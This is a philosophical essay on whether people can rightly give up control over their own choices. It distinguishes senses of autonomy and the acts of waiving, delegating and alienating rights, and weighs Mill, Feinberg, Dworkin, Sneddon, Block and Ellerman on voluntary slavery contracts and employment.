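# Whether a person can rightly give up control over their own choices, to other people or to machines

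## What it means to give up control over one's choices

Autonomy means governing one's own life. The word joins the Greek stems for "self" and "law", and English writers first applied it to states, as in the Oxford English Dictionary's earliest example, from 1623. Its use for individual people is probably a metaphor taken from politics, as the American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg suggested in *Autonomy, Sovereignty, and Privacy* (1983). Some philosophers hold that autonomy is inalienable, meaning that a person cannot validly give it up, even by free consent.

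The idea that people cannot give away their freedom is old in politics. In the Declaration of Independence, the American colonists claimed "certain unalienable Rights", including liberty. Samuel Adams, a leader of the Revolution, wrote that nobody has the power to give his freedom away and "voluntarily become a slave". *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life* (Feinberg, 1977) quotes the passage at length. Yet people hand over decisions every day. They let doctors choose their drugs and spouses choose their holidays, some take vows of obedience, and lately some let software move their money. Hardly anyone objects to all of this. Before judging the claim that autonomy is inalienable, one needs to know what "autonomy" means in it and which of several quite different acts counts as giving it up.

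### Four senses of autonomy

Feinberg wrote that "autonomy", when applied to a person, can mean the capacity to govern oneself, the actual condition of governing oneself, an ideal of character, or a sovereign authority over oneself, which is a kind of right. The claim that autonomy is inalienable means something different for each of these senses.

The capacity to judge and decide is a matter of degree. A small child has less of it than an adult, and a drunk adult less than a sober one. Calling it inalienable is a factual claim that nobody can transfer it to somebody else. A person could still lose it. The libertarian economist Walter Block (2003), in *Toward a Libertarian Theory of Inalienability*, points out that a person could get rid of their own will by having a frontal lobotomy. Nobody else would then have that will, so the example doesn't show that it can be transferred.

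A prisoner may have the full capacity and still lack the actual condition, since other people decide when he eats, sleeps and goes out. The condition can also hold for a life in general and fail in one part of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) gives the example of addicted smokers, who run the rest of their lives well enough. Philosophers disagree about how to describe someone who freely puts themselves under another's command. On a content-neutral account, whether a choice is autonomous depends on how the person made it, not on what they chose, so a nun who has thought hard about her vow of obedience may remain autonomous while she obeys. The encyclopedia reports that other writers also require "substantive independence", and for them a person under such constraint is not autonomous, even if they accepted it voluntarily. Feinberg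 distinguishes autonomously choosing a life from living autonomously. A person might autonomously choose a life in which they have no further say, but it would be misleading to describe them as living autonomously afterward. If that is right, people can end the condition, so "inalienable" must mean either that they ought not to end it or that they remain entitled to resume it, and the second is a claim about a right.

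As an ideal, autonomy is something to live up to. Few people, if any, reach it completely, and nobody can transfer it because nobody owns it. Calling the ideal inalienable means that a person always has reason to pursue it and is wrong to abandon it. Self-authorship, the philosopher Joseph Raz's name for shaping one's life through successive choices, is one such ideal. It is easy to confuse the ideal with the capacity for autonomy, and doing so has harmed people. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* notes that some people have denied that members of oppressed groups are autonomous because those groups did not meet particular criteria of autonomous agency.

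The remaining thing a person might give up is the right to control their own choices, and the word "inalienable" applies most naturally to this right. An inalienable right is one that its holder cannot lose or transfer even by free and informed consent. Feinberg models the right of autonomy on a state's sovereignty over its territory. Each person has a domain made up of their body, privacy, property and at least the large decisions about work, marriage, religion and children, and only that person has authority within it. *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, an essay on his later work, treats the power to waive or transfer almost all of one's autonomy rights as part of this conception of sovereignty. Adams, by contrast, thought that the right to freedom came from God and that its holder could not waive or transfer it.

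The right of self-government is also different from freedom in the sense of having options. A sailor who signs on for six months at sea has very few options until the ship docks, but keeps the right of self-government. According to Feinberg, discussions of this subject have confused the two ever since the nineteenth-century English philosopher John Stuart Mill. People often trade options for money, quiet or a family, and in doing so they exercise their authority over their own lives.

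### Waiving, alienating, forfeiting, delegating, deferring

Waiving a right means releasing someone from a duty they owe you, on one occasion or for a period, while keeping the right itself. A landowner who invites a stranger to walk across her field waives her right to keep him off it. In the usual, weak sense of waiving, she can change her mind at any moment and ask him to leave. Feinberg also recognises a stronger sense, in which a person gives up the protection of a right for a fixed time and cannot regain it until that time ends. His example is a ritual hunt in which every player is both hunter and prey. For one hour, each player releases all the others from the duty not to kill him, and he cannot withdraw that release early, even if he changes his mind.

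To alienate a right is to give it up for good, whether or not someone else acquires it. A man who sells his bicycle alienates his right to it. Writers differ over what the holder of an inalienable right may not do. Block lists definitions on which the holder may not sell it, may not transfer it at all, or may not even relinquish it without a recipient. Many countries let a person give away a kidney but not sell one, which makes the right to a kidney inalienable under the first definition but not the second.

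Forfeiting means losing a right through one's own fault or offence. A negligent motorist forfeits his driving licence whether or not he wants to give it up. John Locke and the jurist William Blackstone held that a murderer forfeits the right to life although nobody can alienate it, so in the classic doctrine a person could still lose an "inalienable" right. The word also did not mean that the state could never take the right away. Feinberg notes that the natural-rights writers tended to use "indefeasible" for that.

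Delegating means letting someone else decide on one's behalf while keeping the power to take the decision back. A woman selling her flat may authorise an agent to accept any offer above a certain price, and she can withdraw that authority until he accepts one. Similarly, a state that grants home rule to a region keeps its ultimate authority and can end the grant, whereas the United Kingdom, in Feinberg's example, gave sovereignty away when it recognised India's independence. *Inalienable Rights* draws the same distinction in discussing the philosopher Robert Nozick's proposal to let people transfer their rights of self-government to a "dominant protective association". The association would not be a delegate, because it would rule in its own name and not in the name of the people who appointed it.

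To defer is to act on another person's judgement or wish instead of one's own. A man who would rather go to the sea but books a trip to the mountains because his wife prefers them is deferring to her wish. If he books it because she knows more about what the children enjoy, he is deferring to her judgement. A person can defer without giving anyone authority. The man's wife may not even know that he has deferred to her, and his rights are unchanged.

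Of these acts, the doctrine of inalienable rights by definition rules out only alienation, and it is easy to confuse alienating a right with giving up the thing it is a right to. Somebody who sells all their goods, gives away the money and lives by begging still has the right to own things and could begin again tomorrow. Feinberg observes that to give up the right itself, they would need a legal system that let them renounce all future ownership in a binding way, as if the state enforced a friar's vow of poverty. He makes the same point about liberty with a man who locks himself in a room and throws away the key, having arranged for someone to bring food and take out the rubbish at nine each morning. If the man wants to leave at ten o'clock, he must wait twenty-three hours, but he keeps his right to liberty even while he goes without liberty.

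The right to govern one's life might be inalienable, or the governing itself might be. How many decisions people may leave to others depends on which it is. Feinberg calls a right discretionary if its holder may choose whether to exercise it, like the right to travel to Boston. He calls it mandatory if the holder also has a duty to exercise it, like a child's right to go to school. If autonomy were a mandatory right, people would have a duty to make their own decisions, and even the man who books the mountains might have to justify himself. If it is discretionary and inalienable, people may leave as many decisions to others as they please, as long as they keep the right to take them back.

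### Impossible, wrong, or not to be enforced

People who say that a person "cannot" give up autonomy may be making any of three claims.

One view is that giving up control is impossible, so a person who signs the paper or says the words transfers nothing. Murray Rothbard, another libertarian economist, argued that the will cannot be transferred. A man can work for someone else today, he wrote in a passage that Block quotes, but "he cannot rid himself of his own will", which may change later and repudiate the deal. Adams made a similar claim about rights. If someone renounced an essential natural right through fear, fraud or mistake, he thought, "the eternal law of reason" would cancel the renunciation. The two claims would need different refutations, because Rothbard's rests on how human beings are made and Adams's on what morality recognises. Block adds that a law against a truly impossible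 transaction is superfluous, as a law against selling square circles would be, and this applies to both claims.

A different claim is that giving up autonomy is possible but wrong. On this view, the handover takes effect, but the person who makes it or the person who accepts it acts wrongly. Anyone who thinks autonomy is a mandatory right will agree, and those who think it is only an ideal may agree too, though an ideal alone more naturally supports regret than blame.

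The remaining claim is that a person can give up autonomy, perhaps without doing wrong, but that courts and police should not hold them to it. Mill's argument against selling oneself into slavery concerns a contract that the law already treats as void. Feinberg notes that a state that declines to enforce an agreement withholds a service but does not make the agreement a crime, so the two parties may keep to it for as long as both wish. He also describes a position on which a free and informed adult can give up any right, but the state may still refuse every request to make this binding, because officials cannot reliably tell whether the consent was fully voluntary.

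The claim that giving up autonomy is impossible is stronger than the claim that agreements to give it up are unenforceable. If giving up autonomy is impossible, there is nothing to enforce. But a court's refusal to uphold an agreement is no evidence that the parties failed to make it.

### Four features of a handover, and four cases

Any handover of decisions has a scope, a duration, terms for whether and how the person can revoke it, and some degree of continuing review. Scope is the range of decisions involved, from a single purchase to everything, and it varies independently of the rest. In Feinberg's example, someone who sells a shop promises the buyer not to open a rival one in the same city. That commitment is irrevocable, but it is not total and may not be permanent. Duration and revocability also vary independently. The ritual hunt lasts an hour and nobody can leave it, while a couple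 may vow to stay together for life and separate the next year.

Review means that the person still looks at what the other party decides, and it does not replace the power to revoke the arrangement. A client may be free to dismiss her lawyer yet never read his letters. The man in the locked room can examine his situation as closely as he likes, but he still cannot leave.

Suppose Ana makes four arrangements. She buys what her financial adviser recommends, and can dismiss him whenever she wants. She signs a lifelong contract to obey another person in everything. She signs a directive on how her doctors should treat her if illness later impairs her judgement, which they are to follow even if she objects at the time. And she lets software pay her bills and invest her savings, up to a limit she has set, without asking her first.

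| Arrangement | Scope | Duration | Can Ana revoke it? | Does she review the results? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The adviser | Her investments | Until she stops | Yes, at any time | Yes, before each purchase and in a yearly statement |
| The contract of obedience | Everything | Her whole life | No, by its terms | She sees them but may not act on what she sees |
| The directive | Her treatment in a future illness | As long as the illness clouds her judgement | Yes while she is well, no once it applies | Before it applies she can reread it; during the illness her view does not count |
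| The software | Payments and investments under her limit | Until she switches it off | Yes, but completed payments stand | Only if she opens the log |

Ana defers to the adviser and delegates to the software. The contract of obedience is an attempt to alienate her right to govern her own life. People who call autonomy inalienable dispute whether the attempt succeeds, so the table's row for the contract records only its terms. The directive is a waiver in the strong sense, because Ana gives up in advance, for the length of an illness, her right to refuse treatment. An ordinary living will is weaker. Feinberg counts it as a waiver that the signer can cancel at any point.

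The adviser recommends purchases and leaves Ana to make them, whereas the software has already spent the money by the time she opens its log. The two arrangements differ in this way even though they look much alike in the table and she can end either one in an afternoon.

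## Mill's argument against selling oneself into slavery

Ana's contract to obey another person for life is close to a case that philosophers have debated since the nineteenth century, in which a free adult sells himself into slavery. The best-known argument against allowing this is part of one paragraph in chapter V of Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill did not use the word "autonomy", but the seller tries to give up his autonomy in the sense of his right to govern his own life.

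Mill's main thesis is that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to other people, and never merely for the adult's own good. He thought that adults may therefore also make agreements about matters that concern only themselves, and that as a general rule they should keep them. But the law sometimes releases people from an agreement because it injures them. Mill's example is a contract to become a slave, which most countries treated as void. He approved of this, and his reasoning runs roughly as follows:

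1. The reason for leaving people's voluntary acts alone, when those acts harm nobody else, is respect for their liberty.
2. A voluntary choice is evidence that what a person chooses is good for him, or at least bearable, and people generally do best when they pursue their good in their own way.
3. Someone who sells himself into slavery gives up all use of his liberty after that single act.
4. The sale therefore defeats the very purpose that justified leaving him free to dispose of himself.
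5. Once he is a slave he cannot leave, so the fact that he stays is no evidence that slavery suits him.
6. A principle of freedom cannot require that people be free to stop being free.
7. So respect for liberty gives the law no reason to uphold the sale, and the law may treat it as void.

The sixth step is the most famous and probably the weakest. Mill wrote that "it is not freedom, to be allowed to alienate his freedom", but "freedom" can mean either the power to decide or the condition of being free, and a person can use the power to end the condition. Feinberg (1986) uses a political example in *Harm to Self* to show that this is not a contradiction. Suppose the Canadian parliament voted unanimously to join the United States, and foreign powers stopped it with threats. Canada could fairly complain that they had violated its sovereignty, even though they had preserved its independence.

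It also doesn't follow that the law has a reason to strike down a contract just because respect for liberty gives the law no reason to uphold it. Mill needs a further reason, and the only one he offers is that the contract injures the person who signs it.

### Marriage, enlistment and suicide

Many other acts close off later choices. A soldier who enlists usually cannot resign before his term ends. A marriage binds the couple for life where the law allows no divorce, and suicide ends all of a person's choices. If giving up one's future liberty defeats the purpose of liberty, Mill needs to explain why the law should allow any of these acts.

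Mill conceded that his reasons for opposing voluntary slavery apply far more widely, but thought that "the necessities of life" set a limit, because people constantly have to accept some restrictions without giving up their freedom altogether. This limit allows a soldier to commit himself for a few years. Mill largely accepted what his argument implied about marriage. He cited the Prussian scholar Wilhelm von Humboldt, who held that contracts for personal services should bind only for a limited time and that either spouse should be able to end a marriage by declaring the wish to. Mill thought Humboldt had passed too quickly over what spouses owe each other and their children, but agreed that these obligations should make little difference to their legal freedom to part. He even doubted whether any contracts, except those about money, should rule out withdrawal entirely.

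Mill's treatment of polygamy fits less well with his argument against slavery contracts. He thought that Mormon marriage put half the community in chains, but he still wanted the law to tolerate it, because the women entered it as voluntarily as women entered other marriages. It is hard to see why the law should allow a woman to choose such a marriage but not allow a person to choose slavery, unless the difference is only one of degree.

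Suicide is the hardest of these cases, because the dead have no liberty left. Feinberg points out that if the aim is to maximize the freedom in a person's life, the state would have to ban all suicide and euthanasia. It would also have to ban cigarettes and fried food, an example he takes from the philosopher Richard Arneson, because they shorten the time people have to be free. Some people welcome the conclusion about suicide. Richard Doerflinger, an opponent of assisted suicide, argued in 1989 that a slave at least has more freedom than a corpse, and that a society that values freedom must discourage suicide for the same reason it forbids people to sell themselves into slavery.

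Mill's fifth step offers an answer. The slave goes on living in a condition that he may come to hate and cannot leave, whereas the dead person isn't in any condition. But someone who relies on this answer is objecting to the risk that a living person will be trapped, not to the loss of liberty as such, and many long contracts that Mill would allow carry the same risk.

### Whether Mill breaks his own rule

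Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism* (1972), defines paternalism roughly as interference with a person's liberty for reasons that refer only to that person's own good. Mill attacks paternalism in his book, and Gerald Dworkin describes the slavery passage as Mill's one exception.

The law's refusal to uphold a slavery contract has practical effects, though one might say it is hardly interference because it only withholds a service. Feinberg notes that if the law recognised the sale, anyone who helped the slave escape would commit something like theft, and the owner could answer a charge of assault or false imprisonment by producing the contract. Without recognition, the owner has no such defence and the slave is free to leave. John Hodson, whom Feinberg cites, concludes that the would-be slave loses nothing by the refusal, because he may still obey in everything.

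A law that leaves every slave free to walk away still allows a person to serve for its own sake, perhaps as a penance. But it takes away an option that someone who wants to be paid might have good reason to want, because a buyer will give a large sum only for a promise he can enforce. Since Mill's stated purpose is to protect the seller, not third parties, Feinberg rightly calls Mill's solution paternalistic in spirit.

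### Preserving future liberty

Gerald Dworkin accepts that the ban is paternalistic and tries to justify it. He first rejects Mill's point about evidence. Although a slave's later conduct is no evidence of what is good for him, the law has to decide about the original choice, which was free, and the person who made it may have been right about his own interests. Dworkin argues that the need to preserve the person's liberty to make future choices justifies refusing the contract. He concludes that the state may act paternalistically only to preserve more freedom for the person it restrains, a principle he calls very narrow.

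He tests how far such a principle extends by asking what protections fully rational people would accept in advance, knowing that they are sometimes ignorant, weak-willed or confused. He compares these protections to insurance policies, and suggests that people would want them against decisions that are far-reaching, potentially dangerous and irreversible. All three features matter. Learning chess may be hard to reverse, since a keen player will struggle to give it up, but it doesn't put a whole way of life at risk. He thinks rational people would accept a compulsory waiting period for suicide but not an absolute ban. Under his principle, slavery seems to need stronger protection, because the slave lives on without the liberty to choose.

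The difficulty is deciding what counts as freedom. If it means the options a person actually has, a kind owner might allow a slave more options than he had before, though only as privileges the owner could withdraw. If it means legal liberty, the slave clearly loses it, but so far Gerald Dworkin has given no reason why a person may not trade legal liberty for something he values more. One could also weight each freedom by how much the person cares about it. Feinberg, following Arneson, warns that the argument then becomes one about satisfying preferences, and that the state could stop people from doing what they want merely because they will regret it later.

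### A ten-year contract

The problem is clearer in a case where a person gives up liberty now to have more of it later. Suppose Tomas is twenty and works a small plot of land in a poor district that he cannot afford to leave. A company offers him a contract under which he must obey its managers in everything for ten years and may not quit. In return it will train him as an engineer, and at thirty he will leave with savings and the right to settle in a country where engineers are in demand. If he refuses, he will have the same few choices at sixty that he has now.

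If Tomas's present life gives him two units of freedom a year, he will have 80 units over the forty years to his sixtieth birthday. Under the contract he would have none for ten years and then five a year for thirty years, for a total of 150. Any such figures are artificial, but the case only requires that the later gain exceed the earlier loss.

The future-liberty argument does not forbid this contract. The argument was meant to preserve a wider range of freedom for the individual, and signing gives Tomas the wider range. If the state refuses to uphold the contract and the company withdraws its offer, the state has narrowed his freedom for his own good, which the principle was supposed to rule out. The risk of abuse could change this conclusion. If there is a real chance that Tomas will die or suffer crippling injury before he is thirty, and his freedom in that event counts as zero, signing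 is better only if his chance of avoiding both is more than about 53 per cent (80 divided by 150). But this is a reason to inspect the company, and it would not rule out contracts with safe companies.

A defender of the argument might say that a person must never be entirely without liberty, even temporarily. That is a different principle and would need its own defence. It would also rule out general anaesthesia, since an anaesthetised patient cannot make choices or change her mind.

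Mill's wording doesn't cover Tomas either, because Tomas gives up ten years of his liberty, not all future use of it. Mill's point about evidence does apply. Tomas is not allowed to leave, so his still being there in the fourth year wouldn't show whether he is content. Mill's general suspicion of irrevocable commitments would also favour a right to quit. Many legal systems would give Tomas that right under their bans on forced labour, but the reason for the right cannot simply be that it leaves him with more freedom over his life.

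The principle might also justify compulsion. If the state may interfere with people to widen their future freedom, perhaps it may make Tomas sign when he turns the offer down. Gerald Dworkin's wording gives some protection here, because he speaks of preserving freedom, and "only" introduces a condition on interference, not a licence for it. But at the end of the essay he suggests that people would most readily accept paternalism which "preserves and enhances" their ability to consider and carry out their own decisions, and an engineering degree might well enhance it. Arneson (1980), in *Mill versus paternalism*, explains the error by distinguishing freedom, the opportunity to act on one's desires, from autonomy, the right to make voluntary choices about one's own life and take responsibility for the consequences. Compulsion might increase Tomas's freedom in the long run and still take away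 a decision that was his to make.

### The utilitarian reading

Mill was a utilitarian, which means he believed acts and rules should be judged by how much well-being they produce. Many critics think he forgot this in *On Liberty* and treated autonomy as the greatest good in itself. Gerald Dworkin finds both kinds of argument in the book. Mill often argues from results, claiming that people know their own interests best and that compulsion usually does more harm than good. Elsewhere he treats the ability to choose, even unwisely, as part of being a person. Dworkin thinks only this second argument could support an absolute ban on paternalism, because claims about results always depend on the evidence.

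Fuchs (2001), in *Autonomy, slavery, and Mill's critique of paternalism*, argues that Mill was consistently utilitarian. On his reading, Mill links autonomy to utility conceptually and implicitly relies on at least three senses of autonomy. Fuchs claims that this reading explains all of Mill's exceptions to his ban on paternalism, including the one for slavery contracts, which Fuchs considers the most notorious.

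Mill's *Principles of Political Economy*, which Gerald Dworkin quotes, offers some support for such a reading. Mill says that people are usually the best judges of their own interests, but he lists exceptions. One is the person who tries to decide irrevocably now what will be best for him at some distant time. His judgement deserves trust when it rests on present, personal experience, and much less when he forms it before the experience and cannot reverse it afterwards. A man who has never been a slave is badly placed to judge forty years of slavery. So a utilitarian can oppose paternalism in general and refuse this contract for the same reason, that people's choices deserve deference as far as they are good guides to their welfare.

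This is a better argument than the one about being "free not to be free", and it explains why Mill was also suspicious of marriages that could not be dissolved. But it makes the ban on contracts like Tomas's depend on how they actually turn out. If people who sold themselves were generally content, or if the money saved enough lives, a utilitarian would have to reconsider.

### Whether anyone can be sure that the seller means it

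Feinberg thinks that a free and informed adult has the power to give up autonomy. He argues that if people are not in principle free to give up their freedom, they do not have full sovereignty over themselves. He therefore looks for grounds on which the state could refuse slavery contracts without overruling a voluntary choice.

The most important argument concerns evidence of consent. The more a person stands to lose, and the harder the loss is to undo, the more certain officials should be that the choice is voluntary. A slavery contract is total and irrevocable. Testing whether someone had chosen it voluntarily would be slow and expensive. Feinberg gives the expense little weight, since the buyer could pay for it and there would be very few applicants. He worries more that even expensive tests would sometimes be wrong, and some mentally ill people would end up as slaves. The state might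 then reasonably presume that every such contract is involuntary, on the principle that it is better to wrongly refuse, say, a hundred people than to wrongly let one through.

Taken literally, that ratio means officials should approve a contract only if they are about 99 per cent sure it is voluntary. Gerald Dworkin, discussing paternalistic laws in general, puts the burden of proof on the other side. He says it is better for two people to ruin themselves than for one to lose his liberty unjustly. The two views might be reconciled, since Feinberg is discussing the refusal of a legal service, not a punishment, and wrongly approving a contract would leave somebody enslaved for life. Still, much depends on the number chosen, and neither writer derives his number from anything.

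Feinberg admits that not everyone who sells himself into slavery is confused. He imagines a benevolent person, neither neurotic nor desperate, who sells himself for ten million dollars, paid in advance to medical research or to support a sickly widow's children. He asks whether this is stranger than risking one's life to race motorcycles. Arneson compared slavery contracts to loans at extortionate interest, where one party is so much weaker that the agreement is not fully voluntary. This doesn't describe the philanthropist, and Feinberg doubts that it describes most of the rational cases he can think of.

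He needs other reasons in the philanthropist's case, and he finds them in what enforcement would involve. If the slave ran away, police would have to hunt him down and bring him back in irons, and the courts would have to prosecute people who hid him. Bystanders would have to either watch this misery or pay to relieve it. Mill's principle allows these reasons because they concern harm to others. They are strong in the case of slavery, but they would be much weaker against a contract whose breach led only to a bill for damages.

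### Deep autonomy

The philosopher Andrew Sneddon (2001) argues in *What's Wrong with Selling Yourself into Slavery?* that the debate has focused on the wrong value. He holds that freedom matters only as a means to autonomy, and that "autonomy" covers two different things. Shallow autonomy concerns single choices. A woman who wants a coffee, and is happy to be someone who wants coffee, chooses it autonomously in this sense even if she has never asked whether the desire is worth having. Deep autonomy is self-rule, which involves reflecting on one's desires and values and directing one's life accordingly. Sneddon uses the term for both the capacity and its exercise, and he holds that the capacity gives a person a right to self-rule.

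A patient who leaves her treatment to a doctor makes fewer choices of her own, but she may still be ruling her life well, since good health will help her carry out her plans. A person who sells himself into slavery does the opposite, using one autonomous choice to give up the right to direct everything that follows. When autonomy in a single choice conflicts with deep autonomy, which is rule over one's life as a whole, Sneddon says deep autonomy matters more.

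His argument that the sale is unjust starts from the claim that two people who are alike in every relevant non-moral respect must have the same moral status. All normal adults have the mental capacities for self-rule, and their right to it depends on those capacities. Signing a contract doesn't change these capacities, so the seller still has the same claim to self-rule as the buyer. Treating the seller as property therefore treats equals unequally, and he does himself an injustice by agreeing to it. Suicide is different because it destroys the capacities along with the right.

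This account handles some cases better than the future-liberty argument does. Sneddon observes that freeing a dying slave is deeply respectful, even though the slave has almost no future in which to use his liberty. On this account, Tomas's contract is unjust if the company takes over his right to direct his life, even if it does so for only ten years and however many options the contract brings him. The contract may be acceptable if he only lets the company direct his working life and keeps the right to take back control.

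But the central step in Sneddon's argument is doubtful. A woman who sells her bicycle loses a right without any change in her brain, because the sale is itself a non-moral fact that changes who owns the bicycle. Sneddon therefore needs to show that the right to self-rule depends only on a person's capacities and that consent cannot affect it, which is very close to what he set out to prove. His argument also has the odd consequence that a man whose capacity for self-rule was destroyed by surgery, and who then became someone's servant, would no longer have the right that makes slavery unjust. Yet he would seem to have lost more than the ordinary slave.

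### Selling what one owns

Some libertarians reject the ban altogether. LibreTexts' *Anarchy State and Utopia (Robert Nozick)* reports that Nozick regarded consensual enslavement contracts between adults as valid and rejected Locke's idea of inalienable rights. Block says Nozick is the only other libertarian writer he knows of who takes this position. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) objects to reading one of Nozick's arguments as support for such contracts. In that argument, people sell shares in their rights until whoever holds a majority of the shares in a person has authority over that person. The book treats this as an allegory of how state power expands, and adds that slavery is incompatible with rights that nobody may violate. That last claim is questionable, because a strict rule against entering a house without the owner's permission still allows people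 to enter with it.

Block gives the fuller defence of selling oneself into slavery. He argues that a person owns something only to the extent that they can sell it. Since people own themselves and their liberty, he concludes, they may sell both, and the law should enforce the sale.

He supports this with a case that is hard to dismiss. A poor man's child has a fatal disease, and the cure costs a million dollars. A rich man will pay if the father becomes his slave, and the father values the child's life far more than his own liberty. But if the law treats the father's liberty as inalienable, he could run away the next day and the police would protect him, so the rich man won't pay. Preserving the father's future choices is no consolation to him, because the law has taken away the choice he cares about. The comparison with extortionate loans doesn't help much either. A cap on the price of bread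 in a famine helps the hungry if the baker keeps selling, but a ban on self-sale leaves the rich man no reason to pay for the cure.

Block also answers some of the obvious objections. Rousseau thought the contract absurd because an absolute master could order the slave to hand back the price. Block replies that the father can pay the doctor before the master gives the order, or the contract can exclude that one command. Rothbard objected that once the slave changes his mind and the master uses force, the slavery is no longer voluntary. Block replies that it is still voluntary, because the slave agreed to the force when he signed and accepted payment for it. Another objection is that nobody can hand over his will. Block answers that the dispute is about who may use force on the slave's body, and that the state can lock up a convict even though he keeps his will.

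The weak point is the claim about ownership. People own things they may not sell, such as prescription medicines. Block can reply that they don't fully own them, but then an opponent can say the same about persons, that each of us has authority over our own life but not the kind of ownership that includes a power to sell it. The two sides disagree about whether we have that kind of ownership, and a definition of "own" cannot settle it.

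Anyone who defends an absolute ban must accept that the father may not save his child the only way he can, even if he understands the bargain and never regrets it. Block must accept that if the father does regret it, a week after the child recovers, the police should force him back to a master who, by Block's own description of the deal, may kill him for disobedience. Feinberg doesn't have to say that the father lacks the right to make the bargain, but his position helps the father no more than a ban would, since the bargain still can't be legally enforced and the rich man still won't pay.

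## Whether responsibility can be handed over along with control

Suppose the father who sold himself to pay for his child's cure robs a neighbour on his master's orders. Most people would still blame him for the robbery, whatever they think of the sale. Two arguments for the inalienability of autonomy start from the fact that people who act on orders remain responsible for what they do. The first is that it is impossible to transfer control over one's own actions, so a contract to do so is void. This argument starts from the capacity to govern oneself and ends with a claim about a right. The second is that people can give up control but it is wrong to, because they will have to answer for acts they never judged for themselves. In this argument, autonomy means actually deciding for oneself, and the conclusion is that people have a duty to keep doing so.

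### What cannot change hands

The Scottish philosopher Francis Hutcheson gave an early version of the impossibility argument in *A System of Moral Philosophy* (1755). For Hutcheson, a right is alienable only if its holder can transfer it effectively and some interest of society or of individuals often requires such transfers. The right to a shovel meets both conditions, since the new owner can dig with it as well as the old one did and people are better off if they can trade tools. The right to judge for oneself meets neither, because, Hutcheson wrote, nobody can really change his "sentiments, judgments, and inward affections" to please somebody else, and no good comes of making him profess what he doesn't believe.

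Protestants had long said the same about faith. *Source-Paper on Inalienability Theory*, a collection of quotations for students, includes Martin Luther's 1523 remark that another person can no more believe for him than go to heaven or hell for him. In 1670 Spinoza made this idea a political right that, he said, a man "cannot abdicate even with consent".

Spinoza and Hutcheson knew that some people believe whatever a priest or a ruler tells them. Hutcheson argued that such a person has already judged the priest or ruler to be wise, or even infallible, and so takes his opinions as evidence. The follower made that judgement himself, though he may have made it badly and perhaps only once in his life.

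This argument is convincing about belief, but a slavery contract mainly governs conduct. Luther granted that rulers can make people obey "by word or deed". A master who wants a field ploughed doesn't need the slave to agree that it should be. Hutcheson also listed people's labour, along with their goods, among the things they can alienate. His argument therefore protects freedom of thought but doesn't settle who may direct a person's labour.

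### The hired criminal

The American philosopher David Ellerman has tried to extend the argument from thought to action. He once published a mock defence of slavery contracts under a pseudonym, to show how weak the usual objections to them were. His own objection, in *The Historical and Modern Arguments Against Contractual Slavery*, uses the example of a hired criminal. Ellerman argues that the criminal would escape responsibility if he could temporarily become a tool in his employer's hands, because tools aren't responsible for anything. But whatever the two have agreed, the criminal still decides to follow instructions, so he remains responsible. Courts take the same view. Ellerman quotes a textbook on the law of master and servant, which explains that both are guilty because "they jointly carried out a criminal venture".

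A man who rents his van to strangers, not knowing that they plan to rob a bank, has done nothing wrong, because they can use the van without him. If he knows the plan and also hires himself out as the driver, he is one of the robbers. He can let others use his van without taking part in what they do with it, but he can't hire himself out without taking part in the work he does for them.

Ellerman's argument can be set out in five steps:

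1. Making decisions and being responsible for one's acts are part of being a person, and nobody can transfer them to anyone else.
2. A slavery contract gives the seller the legal position of a thing, or at best of a child.
3. Signing the contract doesn't change the seller's capacities. All he can do is obey, and he obeys as a responsible adult.
4. The law can treat his obedience as fulfilling the contract, but his legal status then contradicts the facts.
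5. A contract that depends on such a fiction is void, so the right it claims to transfer is inalienable.

Feinberg's main worry was whether officials could ever be sure the seller really consented. Ellerman accepts that some people might consent freely and with full understanding, but he thinks the contract would be void anyway.

Ellerman's best evidence comes from American slave law. One judge before the Civil War wrote that slaves were persons with regard to crimes, since they were rational and could commit them, but things with regard to civil acts. Abolitionists noticed that slaves were conveniently treated as persons whenever somebody wanted to punish them. Ellerman also invents a case to challenge Nozick, in which a man who envies his rich neighbour's dogs signs a contract to become one in return for daily walks and good meat. The law might allow this arrangement, but if the neighbour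 has the man put down, he has committed murder, whatever the contract says. Ellerman also cites a report that Nozick came to accept, late in life, that some rights should be inalienable.

The second step is the weak one. The dog contract and the old slave codes treat a person as less than a person, but a more careful contract need not. Locke ruled out any agreement that gave a master the power of life and death, yet he accepted people selling themselves into what he called "drudgery". Blackstone allowed a master to hold a right to someone's "perpetual service", which he compared to a lifelong apprenticeship. A servant on these terms could remain a person in law and answer for his own crimes. He gives his master a claim to his obedience, and that claim can be transferred even if his will can't, much as a baseball team can trade a player's contract to another team.

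To rule out Locke's drudgery, Ellerman needs the stronger premise that the law relies on a fiction whenever it treats one person's obedience as a transfer of their labour to somebody else. He accepts this premise, and it commits him to a surprising view of ordinary jobs.

### From slavery to wages

If a baker and his employer burgle a shop together, the law treats them as partners in the crime. But when they bake bread together, the employer alone owns the loaves and owes the miller for the flour, and the law treats the baker as a supplier of labor. In *Inalienable Rights*, Ellerman argues that the facts about human responsibility are the same in both cases, and that the employment contract is therefore invalid for the same reason as the slavery contract.

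His objection is that an employee's actions cannot be transferred, whatever the wage or the length of the contract. He also applies the distinction between delegating and alienating to the workplace, where managers direct the workers in the employer's name and not as the workers' delegates. He would keep private property and markets but turn every firm into a democratic organisation whose members are the people who work in it.

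Ellerman's premises rule out a job in a bakery along with slavery, since somebody who cannot transfer his actions for forty years cannot transfer them for forty minutes either. Many readers will take this as proof that the argument contains a mistake. Other writers had noticed the continuity between employment and slavery long before Ellerman. James Mill, John Stuart Mill's father, thought the only difference between an employer and a slave owner was that one buys labour by the day or the year and the other buys it all at once. The economist Paul Samuelson wrote that since abolition a man may not sell himself and "must rent himself at a wage".

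Ellerman can also point out that the law has abolished a respectable contract of this kind before. Under the old English law of coverture, a wife's legal existence merged with her husband's, so she could own property and make contracts only in his name. Blackstone described this as ordinary law. Democratic countries have since abolished it, and a couple can't bring it back by agreement.

Still, responsibility for making something does not settle who should own it. A tailor who makes a coat from a customer's cloth is fully responsible for the coat, but it belongs to the customer because they agreed that it would. If a baker can agree in advance that the loaves will belong to the bakery, the law can uphold that agreement without pretending that he is a tool. Ellerman could answer that the tailor works for himself, whereas the baker works under orders. That difference may be a good reason to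 give bakers a vote in how the bakery is run, but this is an argument about fair government at work, and it doesn't depend on the claim that people can't transfer their actions.

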